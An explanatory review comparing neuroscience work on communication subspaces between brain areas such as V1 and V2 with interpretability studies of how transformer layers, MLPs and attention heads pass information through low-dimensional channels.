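Semedo suggested that communication subspaces let an area send different signals to different areas. If the source area's activity varies in three dimensions, and areas A and B each respond to a different plane in that space, activity perpendicular to A's plane can affect B without affecting A. The source could then change what it sends to each area by changing its pattern of activity, without any change in the connections.

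### How firm is the number of dimensions?

The estimate of about two dimensions depends on several choices, including whether the regression is regularised. Wu and Pillow reanalysed one of the V1–V2 recordings, using 111 V1 neurons to predict 37 V2 neurons. With ordinary reduced-rank regression, R² peaked at rank 4. Adding ridge regularisation, which reduces overfitting by penalising the squared size of the weights, improved the predictions at every rank and moved the peak to rank 7. Noise in the fitted weights had apparently hidden the weaker dimensions.

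The number of dimensions found also depends on the amount of data. When Semedo used only 100 of the 400 trials, the regression found about one dimension for either target. With more trials, both numbers rose and the gap between them widened. In the thesis, Semedo therefore claims that V1–V2 interactions have fewer dimensions than interactions within V1, but doesn't claim to have found the true number.

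Rank also gives weak and strong dimensions equal weight. The participation ratio accounts for their differences in strength by dividing the square of the sum of the predicted variances by the sum of their squares. In the example above, the predicted variances are 1, 4, 9 and 1. The rank is 4, but the participation ratio is 15²/99, or about 2.3, because most of the predicted variance lies along two dimensions.

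A low rank may also result from analysing each stimulus separately. If V2 depended on two dimensions of V1 for each of eight stimuli, but on a different two each time, every separate analysis would find two dimensions although V2 used sixteen in all. Wu and Pillow raise this possibility, and Semedo's thesis partly tests it. When the regression was fitted to all eight orientations together, it needed 5.2 dimensions to predict V2, more than twice as many as before. But V2's own activity had 9.6 dimensions in this analysis, and predicting the V1 target required 9.7, so the contrast between the areas remained.

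The dimensions for different orientations also overlapped. The subspace Semedo found with one orientation made predictions for stripes at right angles about 75% as well as a subspace fitted to those stripes. Some activity was private for all eight orientations, since removing the combined subspace left no ability to predict V2 but 18% of the ability to predict the V1 target. Eight sets of stripes are a very small sample of what an animal sees, though, and the number of dimensions might keep growing with more varied images.

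Subtracting the average responses could also have hidden part of the communication, since the response to the stimulus is presumably most of what V1 has to pass on. Semedo checked this by using the subspace found from the fluctuations to predict V2's full activity, including its response to the stimulus. This subspace performed 85% as well as one fitted to the full activity, compared with 16% for random subspaces of the same size. Fluctuations and responses to the stimulus therefore seem to use much the same dimensions, at least for simple stripes.

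### Does the prediction show communication?

A regression can predict a target area's activity from a source area's even when the source has no influence on the target. Suppose a third area sends a signal z to two unconnected areas. Activity is x = z + e₁ in the first and y = z + e₂ in the second, where z, e₁ and e₂ are independent and each has variance 1. Predicting y from x gives an R² of 0.25, but switching off the first area would not change y. Signals from the target back to the source can also make the regression succeed. For these reasons, Wu and Pillow call the term "communication subspace" misleading.

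Signals may also travel from V2 to V1, because V2 has connections back to V1. Semedo's thesis reports that V1 led V2 early in the response to the stimulus and V2 led V1 later. Bins of 100 milliseconds are too long to separate the two directions, and the main analysis covered a full second of each presentation.

Measuring activity at shorter time scales helps distinguish direct input from signals that both areas receive from elsewhere. In *Feedforward and feedback interactions between visual cortical areas*, Semedo, Jasper and colleagues (2022) measured how strongly activity in V1 and V2 was correlated at different delays. The correlation peaked sharply when V2 followed V1 by 2 to 3 milliseconds, about the time a signal takes to travel between them. The peak was missing when the V1 and V2 neurons responded to different parts of the visual field, and such neurons have few direct connections.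 This is good evidence that some of the correlation comes from direct input. Correlations in which V1 followed V2 were less precise in time, and may partly reflect signals that both areas receive from more distant ones.

Semedo also applied the original method to 40 further data sets in which the V1 and V2 neurons responded to different parts of the visual field. R² for V2 fell to 0.06, and a single dimension, which coincided with V1's largest fluctuation, was usually enough for the prediction. One reading is that a broad fluctuation runs through both areas whether or not the recorded neurons are connected, and that direct connections add the smaller, more specific dimensions. If so, part of the communication subspace in the main experiment may not reflect communication between V1 and V2.

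*Estimating null and potent modes of feedforward communication in a computational model* argues against a large role for other areas because projections from V1 make up about 95% of the inputs to V2. But this figure is anatomical, and a small share of the inputs could still cause a large share of the fluctuations if those inputs all varied together. The figure also doesn't cover signals from V2 to V1.

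### Silencing one area

The direct test is to switch off one area and see what changes in the other. Javadzadeh and Hofer (2022), in *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas*, did this in mice with V1 and LM, a higher visual area that resembles V2 in primates. They silenced one area for 150 milliseconds by using light to activate its inhibitory neurons, and recorded from the other. The mice were looking at striped patterns, one of which meant that licking a spout would bring a reward. The silencing began at one of eight times while the pattern was on the screen.

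Silencing V1 lowered LM's firing rates by a median of 33%, and about 55% of LM neurons responded significantly in at least one time window. Silencing LM affected about 47% of V1 neurons, but some became more active and others less, so the median change was only 4%. Silencing LM early still made it harder to tell from V1's activity which pattern the mouse was seeing, so feedback from LM affected what V1 represented.

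Javadzadeh and Hofer also examined which activity pattern in the target depended on the source. For each time window, they found the direction in the target's activity that best separated trials with and without silencing. They compared these directions across windows by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity decayed with a time constant of about 120 milliseconds in most conditions. For feedback from LM to V1 during the rewarded pattern, the time constant was about 15 milliseconds, with a large uncertainty (0 to 46). The average activity patterns within each area changed much more slowly.

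These results show that the two areas influence each other, which regression could not show. The influence may be indirect, because signals could travel through other structures such as the thalamus. The results also suggest that a single subspace fitted to a whole second of activity is an average of several subspaces.

The experiment doesn't test the central claim about private dimensions. Silencing V1 removes all of its activity, so it can't show which patterns in V1 affect LM. The directions Javadzadeh and Hofer measured are in the target area, whereas the communication subspace is in the source. To test the claim, researchers would have to change V1's activity along a supposedly private dimension and check whether V2's activity changes. This is very difficult in a brain but fairly easy in a transformer, where a researcher can add any vector to a layer's activation.

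### Shared activity and behaviour

In awake animals, movement and alertness can affect many brain areas at once. Stringer et al. and others show that movement accounts for part of the activity in mouse visual cortex, even in V1. If running raises activity in two areas, each will help to predict the other, and the pattern associated with running will look like a dimension of communication. Talluri et al. (2023) didn't find the same effect in macaque V1, V2 or V3, so movement may matter less there. Movement also can't explain the results from anaesthetised monkeys, though other changes in brain state might.

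Shared activity of this kind may still be useful to the animal. For *Hippocampal–Prefrontal Communication Subspaces Align with Behavioral and Network Patterns*, Young, Shin and colleagues (2025) recorded from CA1, a part of the hippocampus, and the prefrontal cortex in seven rats as they learned to alternate between the arms of a W-shaped track. Rats need both areas for this task. As in the monkeys, reduced-rank regression found fewer dimensions between the two areas than within CA1.

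To relate the activity to behaviour, Young and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis, which finds pairs of directions, one in CA1 and one in the prefrontal cortex, along which activity is most correlated. For each pair, U is the activity along the CA1 direction and V is the activity along the prefrontal one. They called (U + V)/√2 "shared" activity and (U − V)/√2 "local" activity. With the ten most correlated pairs, shared activity predicted several aspects of behaviour, including the rat's position, its turns and how much it moved its head from side to side before a choice. Local activity predicted almost nothing about the rat's behaviour.

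This is weaker evidence than it may seem that behaviour depends on what passes between areas, because "local" here means only a mismatch between the two areas along directions they normally share. It excludes most activity confined to one area, and Young and colleagues note that they did not examine such private activity.

The definition also makes this result more likely. Suppose both areas represent the rat's position p, each with its own noise, so that U = p + e₁ and V = p + e₂. The position cancels in the difference, U − V = e₁ − e₂, but adding U and V strengthens it relative to the noise. Shared activity would then predict position and local activity would not, whether CA1 had sent the information to the prefrontal cortex or both had received it from somewhere else. Shared activity also had less of an advantage when Young and colleagues fitted separate models to each stage of learning.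 It still predicted speed and position better than local activity did, but the two did about equally well on most yes-or-no questions, such as whether the rat was turning left or right.

Recordings from many areas complicate the idea that an area communicates with each target through a separate channel. According to Young and colleagues, MacDowell et al. (2025) found that the subspaces linking one region to its various targets often overlapped. Wu and Pillow cite the same work as evidence that the main dimensions of communication often line up with those that represent task-relevant variables, depending on context. An area may therefore send much the same task information to several others, and activity that is private with respect to one target can be important to another. For example, V4 may well use some of the dimensions that V2 doesn't.

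The evidence on whether these subspaces change is mixed. Srinath et al. (2021) found that attention increased the flow of information between groups of neurons without changing the communication subspace, whereas Javadzadeh and Hofer saw changes within a fraction of a second. The studies measured different things, in different species and tasks and over different time scales, so they don't necessarily conflict.

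### When linear prediction fails

These regressions are all linear, but V2 probably isn't a linear function of V1. A linear method can't predict an XOR at all, so a communication subspace could in principle miss an important computation. Semedo found signs of nonlinearity in the recordings. In simulated data with one fixed linear map from V1 to V2, a subspace found with one orientation worked equally well for the others. In the recordings, it worked less well the more the orientations differed.

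Reduced-rank regression seems to estimate the number of dimensions well even when the relationship between areas is mildly nonlinear. Semedo simulated a V2 in which each neuron squared a weighted sum of V1 activity and then produced noisy spikes, and the regression found close to the true number of dimensions. Its predictions don't need to be accurate for this to work, but each dimension must have some linear correlation with the target.

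Semedo looked for V1 dimensions with no linear correlation to V2 by subtracting the linear predictions from V2's activity and applying distance covariance analysis, which can detect any kind of statistical dependence. Some dependence on V1 remained, so the relation between the areas was partly nonlinear. But this dependence involved only V1 dimensions within the communication subspace that the regression had already found. The linear method had therefore found the right inputs without capturing everything V2 did with them. This may not hold for other pairs of areas, or for richer stimuli than drifting stripes.

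Linear prediction can also fail because the receiving area generates activity of its own. Gozel and Doiron (2024), in *Between-area communication through the lens of within-area neuronal dynamics*, studied this in simulated networks, where they knew exactly how the sender was connected to the receiver. They applied reduced-rank regression to samples of 50 neurons from each. When the receiver produced its own population-wide fluctuations, its activity was no longer close to a linear function of the sender's, and linear prediction could become poor even though the connections remained. A low R² between two areas may therefore mean that little passes between them, or that the receiving area transforms its input heavily.

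## How well does one transformer layer predict a later one?

The closest transformer counterpart of the V1–V2 experiment is a set of linear maps between layers. Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, used the residual stream at one layer to predict the stream k layers later at the same token position:

x̂ₗ₊ₖ = T xₗ + b

T is a matrix of weights with rank at most r, and b is a list of constants. Szablewski and Masiak fitted both by ridge regression to activations from Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. They used 250,000 tokens and held out a fifth for testing.

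Szablewski and Masiak scored the predictions one feature at a time. Each feature in the later layer's dictionary has a direction d, and the dot product d·x measures how far the residual stream extends along it. R² then measures how well the predicted values, d·x̂ₗ₊ₖ, match the true values, d·xₗ₊ₖ. A high R² means linear transport, in which the feature's value was already available in linear form k layers earlier. They take a low R² as a sign that the layers in between computed the feature.

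Szablewski and Masiak scored only about 5% of the features in each dictionary, preferring those with a coherent meaning and a strong effect on the output. They scored each feature only on tokens where it was active, and left out features with an R² below −1.

### What the operators predict

The operators predicted many layer-10 features with an R² above 0.95 from one or four layers earlier. Fewer features reached that score over longer gaps. Transport was also less common into later layers, even over short gaps. Szablewski and Masiak suggest that early layers have room to add features without removing old ones, while later layers overwrite more.

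The result for layer 21 doesn't fit this account. The average R² for predicting that layer fell until the gap reached ten layers, then rose again as the source moved closer to the start of the model. Szablewski and Masiak don't explain why. Perhaps some features at layer 21 depend mostly on the current token, which is easy to read in the first few layers, but the experiment doesn't test that.

To estimate how many dimensions take part, they turned from single features to the whole stream and used canonical correlation analysis. If ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on are the correlations between the paired directions, in descending order, and the later stream is rescaled to vary equally in all n directions, then no linear map of rank r can do better than

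R²(ceiling) = (ρ₁² + … + ρᵣ²) / n

Transport efficiency is the operator's own R², after the same rescaling, divided by this ceiling. The effective dimension is the participation ratio of the squared correlations:

effective dimension = (Σρᵢ²)² / Σρᵢ⁴

| Gap before layer 10 | Effective dimension | Share of the stream's 2,304 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2,198 | 95% |
| 7 layers | 1,453 | 63% |
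| 10 layers | 1,291 | 56% |

An effective dimension of 1,291 doesn't mean that 1,291 dimensions pass through ten layers intact, because effective dimension depends only on how evenly the correlations are spread, whatever their strength. In a stream with four dimensions, it is 4 whether all four squared correlations are 0.9 or all four are 0.1, although the ceiling on R² drops from 0.9 to 0.1. If two are 0.9 and two are 0.1, the effective dimension is about 2.4. The figure of 1,291 therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the V1–V2 regressions, which needed about two dimensions.

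Transport efficiency rose almost in proportion to the operator's rank for neighbouring layers, but levelled off early and at lower values for gaps of 7 and 10 layers. Szablewski and Masiak interpret the early plateau as evidence of a smaller shared subspace. However, they limited the rank using a singular value decomposition of the operator's weights, which Wu and Pillow warn against confusing with reduced-rank regression. A low-rank operator may therefore score badly because it kept the wrong directions, even if a few good ones exist.

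Szablewski and Masiak also tested the predictions inside the model. They replaced the stream at five of 256 token positions with the operator's prediction and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse the model predicts text. With gaps below five layers, the rise was under 1.2% of the rise from setting the stream to zero at those positions. With a gap of ten, it was 7.1%. Replacing every position gave an increase of at most 13.5%. The operators clearly preserve most of what the model needs, but zeroing is a very easy baseline to beat. The paper doesn't report a comparison with a harder one, copying the earlier vector forward unchanged.

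The study covers one model and predicts each position in the later layer only from the same position in the earlier one, so it leaves out anything that attention moves between tokens. Szablewski and Masiak acknowledge both limits.

### The vector that every layer carries forward

A more basic reason the operators do well is that each layer only adds its output, Fₗ(xₗ), to the stream, so most of what a linear map has to predict is its own input.

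For ordinary linear regression, the effect on R² is easy to work out. The best prediction of xₗ₊₁ is xₗ plus the best prediction of the added output Fₗ, so predicting the stream and predicting the added output leave exactly the same error. Only the variance that we divide by changes:

1 − R²(stream) = (1 − R²(added output)) × Var(added output) / Var(stream)

Suppose the carried vector has a variance of 100 and the layer adds an unrelated output with a variance of 4. A linear prediction from the carried vector has an R² of 0 for the added output but 100/104, or 0.96, for the next layer's stream. After ten such layers, the R² for the stream is 100/140, or 0.71. Linear prediction captures none of the model's computation here, yet it is nearly perfect between neighbouring layers and gets worse with distance, which is the main pattern in the operators' scores. The effective dimension would also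 be close to the full width, because the carried vector accounts for most of the variance in every direction.

The brain has no equivalent of the residual stream. V2 consists of different neurons from V1, and V1's activity reaches V2 only if connections carry it there. A small communication subspace in the brain therefore isn't directly comparable to a nearly full one in the residual stream.

Scoring features individually reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If layer 10 is the first to write a feature, the residual stream at layer 9 contains little of it to carry forward, so a low R² is informative. If the feature was already in the stream, a high R² mainly shows that no layer erased it. The scores still help separate old features from new ones.

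Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) had already found the same effect in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*. They measured how well a linear map predicts each layer's vectors from the previous layer's, using a score equivalent to R², in models including GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM. The scores were around 0.99, but fell markedly when they predicted only the difference between the two layers' vectors. The likely reason for the high scores, which they give, is that each layer's output is very small compared with the residual stream.

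Razzhigaev and colleagues also trained small models with a penalty that pushed neighbouring layers' vectors to point in the same direction. The layers became more similar, but their added outputs became less linear. So similarity between two layers is a poor guide to how much nonlinear computation happens between them. Averages can also hide the few tokens that, in some layers of OPT-1.3B, had far larger prediction errors than the rest. The researchers suspect that these tokens matter a lot to the model's behaviour.

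### Predicting only what a layer adds

A fairer test is to predict only what the later layer adds to the residual stream. Within a layer, the MLP reads the stream after attention has updated it, according to the equations in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods. Researchers have tested attention and the MLP separately.

Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, computed the exact best linear prediction of each MLP's output from its input in three small models, GPT-2, Pythia-160m and llama-160m, and scored it on held-out text. Each model has 12 layers and 768 dimensions. Across the 36 MLPs, R² ranged from 0.22 to 0.996, with no consistent trend from early to late layers. In GPT-2, the third MLP was almost perfectly linear and the ninth was the least linear. Pythia has the same size and activation function as GPT-2, but its R² varies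 across layers very differently, so the differences come from training. Each model's pattern hardly changed when Whipp switched from encyclopedia articles to *Moby-Dick* or a book of mathematical puzzles.

Whipp also applied reduced-rank regression, so this is the closest analogue to the V1–V2 analysis. The table shows results for four of the MLPs. The third column is the median R² across the 768 output dimensions, each measured separately. The fourth is the smallest rank that achieves 90% of the full map's R², and the last is the rise in perplexity when the linear map replaces the MLP.

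| MLP | R² | Median R² per dimension | Rank needed | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, first | 0.79 | 0.63 | 202 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2, second | 0.95 | 0.26 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Pythia, first | 0.92 | 0.89 | 376 | 52 |
| llama, first | 0.96 | 0.68 | 193 | 76 |

GPT-2's second MLP has a rank of 1 because one output dimension has about 100 times the median variance, and the regression can predict it from a single source dimension. Most of the other outputs are barely predictable, so the low rank doesn't indicate a very small communication subspace. In the other three MLPs, the prediction works for most outputs but uses between a quarter and a half of the available dimensions. Neither case resembles V1 and V2, where a few dimensions gave all the predictive power the regression could find.

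The last column shows that a high R² can be misleading. The linear map for llama's first MLP explains 96% of the variance, but replacing the MLP with it ruins the model's predictions. The unexplained 4% evidently contains something that later layers depend on.

Whipp then tested whether the nonlinear part consists of a few simple products of input features, such as an AND or XOR of two features. Adding products of rank 16 to the linear map raised R² by less than 0.01 in the median MLP and by 0.13 at most, so a few conjunctions don't account for the nonlinear part. But these MLPs have about 3,000 neurons each, and sixteen products could easily miss thousands of simple conjunctions.

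Larger models may be much less linear. In two MLPs of TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, R² was only 0.04 to 0.07. But the median R² for individual output dimensions was below zero on held-out text, a common sign of overfitting. Whipp treats the result only as an indication of direction.

For attention, the best evidence comes from work on making models faster. In *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025) replaced whole attention layers with linear maps from each token's own vector, which can't use information from other tokens. They used canonical correlations to calculate an upper bound on the error from replacing each layer, then replaced the layers with the lowest bounds. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and scores 70.2 when intact.

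| Attention layers changed | Replaced with linear maps | Removed outright |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 69.8 | 69.8 |
| 12 | 69.1 | 67.9 |
| 16 | 62.5 | 55.2 |

Replacing up to 12 attention layers with linear maps preserves performance well, but so does removing those layers. Most of the preserved performance therefore shows that these attention layers matter little on these benchmarks. Only the gap between the columns is evidence that linear prediction captured something useful. Replacing eight complete layers, including their MLPs, cut the score to 59.3.

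None of these tests spans several layers at once. A fair version of the transport experiment would use xₗ and the streams at earlier positions to predict xₗ₊ₖ − xₗ, which is everything the layers in between added. Reduced-rank regression would show how many source dimensions the prediction needs. Poduval and colleagues did something close to this when they trained dictionaries on the part of a layer that regression couldn't predict, but they used the regression to prepare training data and didn't count dimensions.

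### How features in neighbouring layers combine

Szablewski and Masiak note a third limit, which is that their method underestimates how many features are new. A linear operator can combine features as well as carry them forward, so if a later feature is the sum of two earlier ones, the operator predicts it perfectly and the method counts it as transported.

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) compared the activity of each pair of features in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small. They ran 10 million tokens through the model and its dictionaries, which have 24,576 features per layer. They counted a feature as "passed through" if its activity had a correlation of at least 0.95 with that of some feature in the next layer. For example, a feature for the word "panic" passed through the first six layers. But more than half of the features at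 each layer had no such match in the next one, and in later layers this share rose to 80%.

That seems to be far more change than the transport operators found, but the two methods count different things. An operator can use the whole stream to predict a feature, whereas a match requires a single counterpart. If the next dictionary splits "panic" into two narrower features, the match fails even though the stream still contains the information. Balcells and colleagues looked for the missing features in the next dictionary's reconstruction error and found no sign of them, so they suggest splitting and merging as explanations. The 0.95 threshold was also a judgement call, based on whether pairs of automatically written descriptions seemed to mean the same thing.

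They also looked for logic gates. If two earlier features are almost always active whenever a later one is, the later one might be their AND. For example, a layer-2 feature for Estonia fired only when two layer-1 features both did, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially in Estonia. If a later feature is active whenever either of two earlier ones is, it might be their OR.

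These tests check only half of each definition. The Estonia test, for example, doesn't check that the feature is active whenever both inputs are, as an AND must be. A plain copy of the second layer-1 feature would also pass, as long as the Baltic feature is active whenever a text mentions Estonia. Ablation partly supported a causal reading, since removing an earlier feature tended to change a later one more when the two were more similar, but the relation was weak. Ablation could also miss real causes, because when two earlier features can each activate a later one, removing only one has no effect.

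Other methods match features by their weights, without running the model on any text. *Mechanistic Permutability* describes a method that pairs features across layers of Gemma 2 by minimising the difference between their dictionary weights. A simpler method measures the cosine similarity between two features' directions. This should work well for features that the residual stream carries forward, but a newly computed feature may point in a different direction from any of the features that produced it.

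Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, measured how much such matching misses. They trained separate dictionaries for the stream before layer 8 of Pythia-160M, for that layer's MLP output and for the stream after it. They then searched for triples in which a stream feature s and an MLP feature u together predict a later feature t, using this score:

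(E[t | s, u] − E[t | s] − E[t | u] + E[t]) / SD(t)

Each E is the average of t over the tokens where the listed features are active, and SD is the standard deviation. If s and u are independent, the score is 0 when t is a copy of s or the sum of s and u. If s and u are independent bits that are each 1 half the time, the score is about 0.58 when t is their AND and −1 when t is their XOR. The score therefore distinguishes a conjunction from a copy, unlike the R² of a linear prediction.

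To test the triples, Droste and colleagues removed u from the MLP's output and checked whether t changed by at least two standard deviations. It did for 38,125 of 262,735 triples. In 88% of those, neither s nor u had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with t, so matching by direction would have missed them. In Gemma 3 4B, where they tested only the 30,000 highest-scoring triples, the figure was 54%. They also removed stream features and measured the effect on MLP features, which was strong for 92% of the 4,096 top-ranked pairs.

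This is good evidence that many features at one layer result from an earlier feature and a new contribution acting together. But some of the interaction may come from the dictionaries. A feature becomes active only when the stream extends far enough in its direction. Two contributions can each fall short of this threshold but cross it when added, and the score would then show an interaction even though the model only added them.

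### Predicting the output from an intermediate layer

Other methods predict the model's output from an intermediate layer. The logit lens applies the model's final readout to an intermediate activation to see which next token the model would favour if it stopped there. The tuned lens first passes the activation through a linear map, called a translator, trained to make the resulting token probabilities match the model's final ones.

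Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, limited the rank of this map. Leaving out a constant scaling factor and an added constant vector, their translator turns an activation x into

x + B A x

where A reduces x to r numbers and B turns those into a full-sized vector. The carried-forward vector is built in, so the rank limit applies only to the correction. In that respect the method is closer to the fair test than the transport operators are.

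In GPT-2 small, a rank-64 translator for the last layer matched the model's output almost as well as a full-rank one. Its KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, was within 7% of the full-rank translator's. However, the full-rank translator's correction isn't itself low-rank. Its best rank-64 approximation captures only 59% of its squared size, and replacing the correction with that approximation raised the KL divergence by 54%.

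Pettyjohn and colleagues explain this by noting that a translator needs to be accurate only for activations the model actually produces, and only for differences that affect the output probabilities. Two maps with very different weights can agree on both. The number of dimensions in a fitted map's weights is therefore a poor estimate of how many dimensions a prediction needs, which is another reason to be cautious about the transport operators' early plateau.

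The 7% figure comes from the last layer, where there is little left to correct. Averaged over all 12 layers, the KL divergence was 0.600 for rank 64 and 0.543 for full rank. At the first layer, the two translators gave the same most likely token only 57% of the time. Because the target is the next token, a translator can also omit anything the model stores at one position for use at a later one.

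A trained translator can predict the model's answer from cues in an early layer before the model has computed it. The Jacobian lens paper, whose method needs no trained translator, calls this a tendency to "skip ahead". A good prediction therefore doesn't show that the model uses the same information in the same way as the translator.

Pettyjohn and colleagues used lenses to look for toxic content in six kinds of component in an 8-billion-parameter model, then tried to make the model's text less toxic by changing each kind. The MLP outputs showed the weakest signs of toxicity, but changing them reduced the text's toxicity the most. The MLP inputs scored high for toxicity, but changing them made the text more toxic.

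## Do parts of a transformer communicate through small subspaces?

Linear prediction between whole layers uses a large share of the available dimensions, but a whole layer holds information used by many components. In GPT-2 small, each attention head can read only 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions through any one of its weight matrices, though the 12 heads in a layer can together cover all 768. Studying one component that writes to the stream and one that later reads from it is closer to the V1–V2 experiment.

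### Measuring the match between a writer and a reader

An attention head has two main matrices. The QK matrix determines which tokens the head attends to. It scores each earlier token by combining that token's stream with the current token's stream, and the head turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. The OV matrix determines what the head copies from those tokens into the current token's stream.

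An earlier head can affect a later one by changing either side of the QK score or by changing the content that the later head copies. Elhage and colleagues call these query, key and value composition, and they proposed a "composition score" to measure each from the weights alone. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, extends the score to any pair of components and calls it the coupling coefficient:

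C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

W is the matrix through which one component writes to the stream, and R is the matrix through which the other reads from it. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For two neurons, C is just the cosine of the angle between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads, ignoring its sign. For larger matrices, C² is a weighted average of squared cosines:

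C² = Σ pₖ qₗ cos²θₖₗ

Here pₖ is the share of the reader's squared weight on its k-th input direction, qₗ is the share of the writer's squared weight on its l-th output direction, and θₖₗ is the angle between those directions. If the writer divides its output evenly between two perpendicular directions, C² is ½ when the reader reads only one of them and 0 when it reads neither.

Rotating either component's directions at random makes C² average exactly 1/d, where d is the width of the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, this chance level is 1/768, or about 0.0013.

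C is high only when two components match well and do so over few dimensions. If two heads use the same 64 directions, and use them all equally, they match perfectly but have a C² of only 1/64. A low score can therefore mean that two components hardly match or that they match over many dimensions.

### One- and two-dimensional channels in GPT-2 small

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) studied attention heads that earlier research had shown to interact. It used the same task as Dhor and Chen's experiment, in which "John" appears twice in the prompt and the model has to answer "Mary". A duplicate-token head detects the repeated name, inhibition heads use this to steer attention away from that name, and a mover head copies the other name.

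At first, the composition score didn't reliably distinguish these heads from random ones, so Merullo and colleagues used a singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 components. Each component reads one direction and writes one direction. In one inhibition head, a single component matched the mover head with a score five standard deviations above the average of the other 63. The duplicate-token head matched the inhibition heads mainly through two components.

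Splitting the matrix makes a shared direction easier to detect. Suppose two heads each use 64 directions equally, share exactly one, and otherwise match only by chance. The shared direction raises C² from the chance level of 0.00130 to 0.00151, an increase of only 16%. If we take only the writing head's component for the shared direction, C² is 1/64, or 12 times the chance level.

To test whether the model uses these components, Merullo and colleagues removed them one at a time. They measured the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the repeated one. Removing the best-matching component from an inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7–14%, although it had little effect for one of the four heads. When they kept only the best-matching component of each inhibition head, the average difference was 0.3, compared with 0.7 in the intact model. When they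 instead kept each head's strongest component, the difference was 0.04.

The channel carries a name's position in the prompt rather than the name itself. The researchers replaced an inhibition head's output with points along one component's output direction. Depending on which way they moved along this direction, the mover head avoided either the first or the second name in the prompt, regardless of what the names were.

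They found a similar one-dimensional channel in Pythia-160M, but no dominant component in their example of key composition, so not every pair of interacting heads has such a narrow channel.

The same inhibition heads help GPT-2 small recall items from a list. Merullo and colleagues wrote prompts that list several objects and then repeat all but one in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. Changing one component could move the mover head's attention only to the first or last object. By changing three components, one from each of three inhibition heads, the researchers could also direct it to the objects in between. Each list position had its own region in the three-dimensional space of these components. With about nine or ten objects, the regions became small and began to break up.

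Setting the three components to the region for the correct object raised accuracy on three-object lists from 64% to 86%. On eight-object lists, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieved on four-object lists. The researchers had to supply the position of the correct answer, so the gain shows that later layers can use the signal and that the model often fails to set it correctly. Crowding in this space may partly explain why the model struggles with long lists, but longer lists could also be harder for other reasons.

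### A map of every connection

Merullo and colleagues used earlier work to choose which heads to examine. Wang calculated C for every pair of writer and reader in seven models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In each model, 70–89% of head pairs were more than two standard deviations from chance. Many pairs matched better than chance, but many others matched worse, meaning that the later head reads directions nearly perpendicular to those the earlier one writes. In models with random weights, only 2–3% of pairs were that far from chance on either side. During Pythia's training, the strong matches appeared within the first thousand steps, and the worse-than-chance matches developed later.

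These percentages don't mean that most heads communicate, because training can align many matrices with the same few directions, which moves their scores away from chance even if a particular pair exchanges nothing useful. Wang therefore used a stricter test that compares each pair with others of the same kind that are the same number of layers apart. In GPT-2 small, 1,051 of 28,512 possible head-to-head connections passed.

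The map can also miss narrow channels. A pair that shares a single direction, as in the example above, would score about 8 standard deviations above chance, but the typical well-matched pair in GPT-2 small scores 15 to 18 above. This probably explains why Merullo and colleagues found the score for whole heads so noisy.

Wang next grouped GPT-2 small's heads by their connections. One group of 30 contained all five of the model's main induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. To measure this copying, Wang gave the model a block of 128 random tokens followed by the same block. The model can predict the second block only by copying, so the drop in loss from the first block to the second measures how well it copies.

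Fixing the outputs of all 30 heads at their averages removed 94.7% of this drop. Doing the same to random sets of heads, matched for number and layer, removed a median of 1.9%. The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8%, so some of the other heads identified from the weights also matter for copying.

The result was just as clear in GPT-2 medium, but less so in some other models. In GPT-Neo, ablating random sets removed 64–97% of the copying, so the test shows little. In Pythia-2.8B, the group contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. Ablating it removed 97.1% of the copying, compared with 2.9% for a random set of other heads. A set matched by layer removed 90.5%, but half of its heads had to come from the group. These results show that weights can reveal which heads work together. Because ablation removes each head's whole signal, it can't show how many dimensions the heads use.

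Connections between MLP neurons are one-dimensional because each neuron reads from one direction and writes to one. GPT-2 small has 2,066 pairs of neurons whose directions have a cosine of at least 0.5, while chance would produce essentially none. But the neurons' effect on copying was spread across many of them. Ablating the 100 neurons that best matched the induction heads removed less than 1% of the copying, and ablating the top 1,000 removed 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons.

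### Two directions that copying depends on

Wang also looked for directions that many heads share, by combining the read and write matrices of all heads with the model's input and output matrices. From the ten leading directions, Wang chose the two most strongly related to a token's position compared with its identity, because induction depends on position. For the Pythia models, which have no separate position matrix, Wang also used activations to make this choice.

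The next experiment deleted these two directions from the stream at every layer. The table compares this with deleting the top two directions from principal component analysis (PCA) of the activations. Each cell gives the share of copying removed, then the increase in loss on ordinary text, in nats. The table omits GPT-Neo because deleting two random directions removed most of its copying.

| Model | Wang's two directions | Top two PCA directions | Two random directions |
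|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92%, +1.6 | 87%, +7.0 | 0.2%, +0.1 |
| GPT-2 medium | 83%, +3.4 | 89%, +7.7 | 1.3%, +0.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 82%, +1.3 | 87%, +3.4 | 0.1%, 0.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 96%, +8.1 | 42%, +3.8 | 3.0%, +0.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 86%, +9.7 | 78%, +7.2 | 0.2%, 0.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 90%, +8.6 | 85%, +8.2 | 0.2%, 0.0 |

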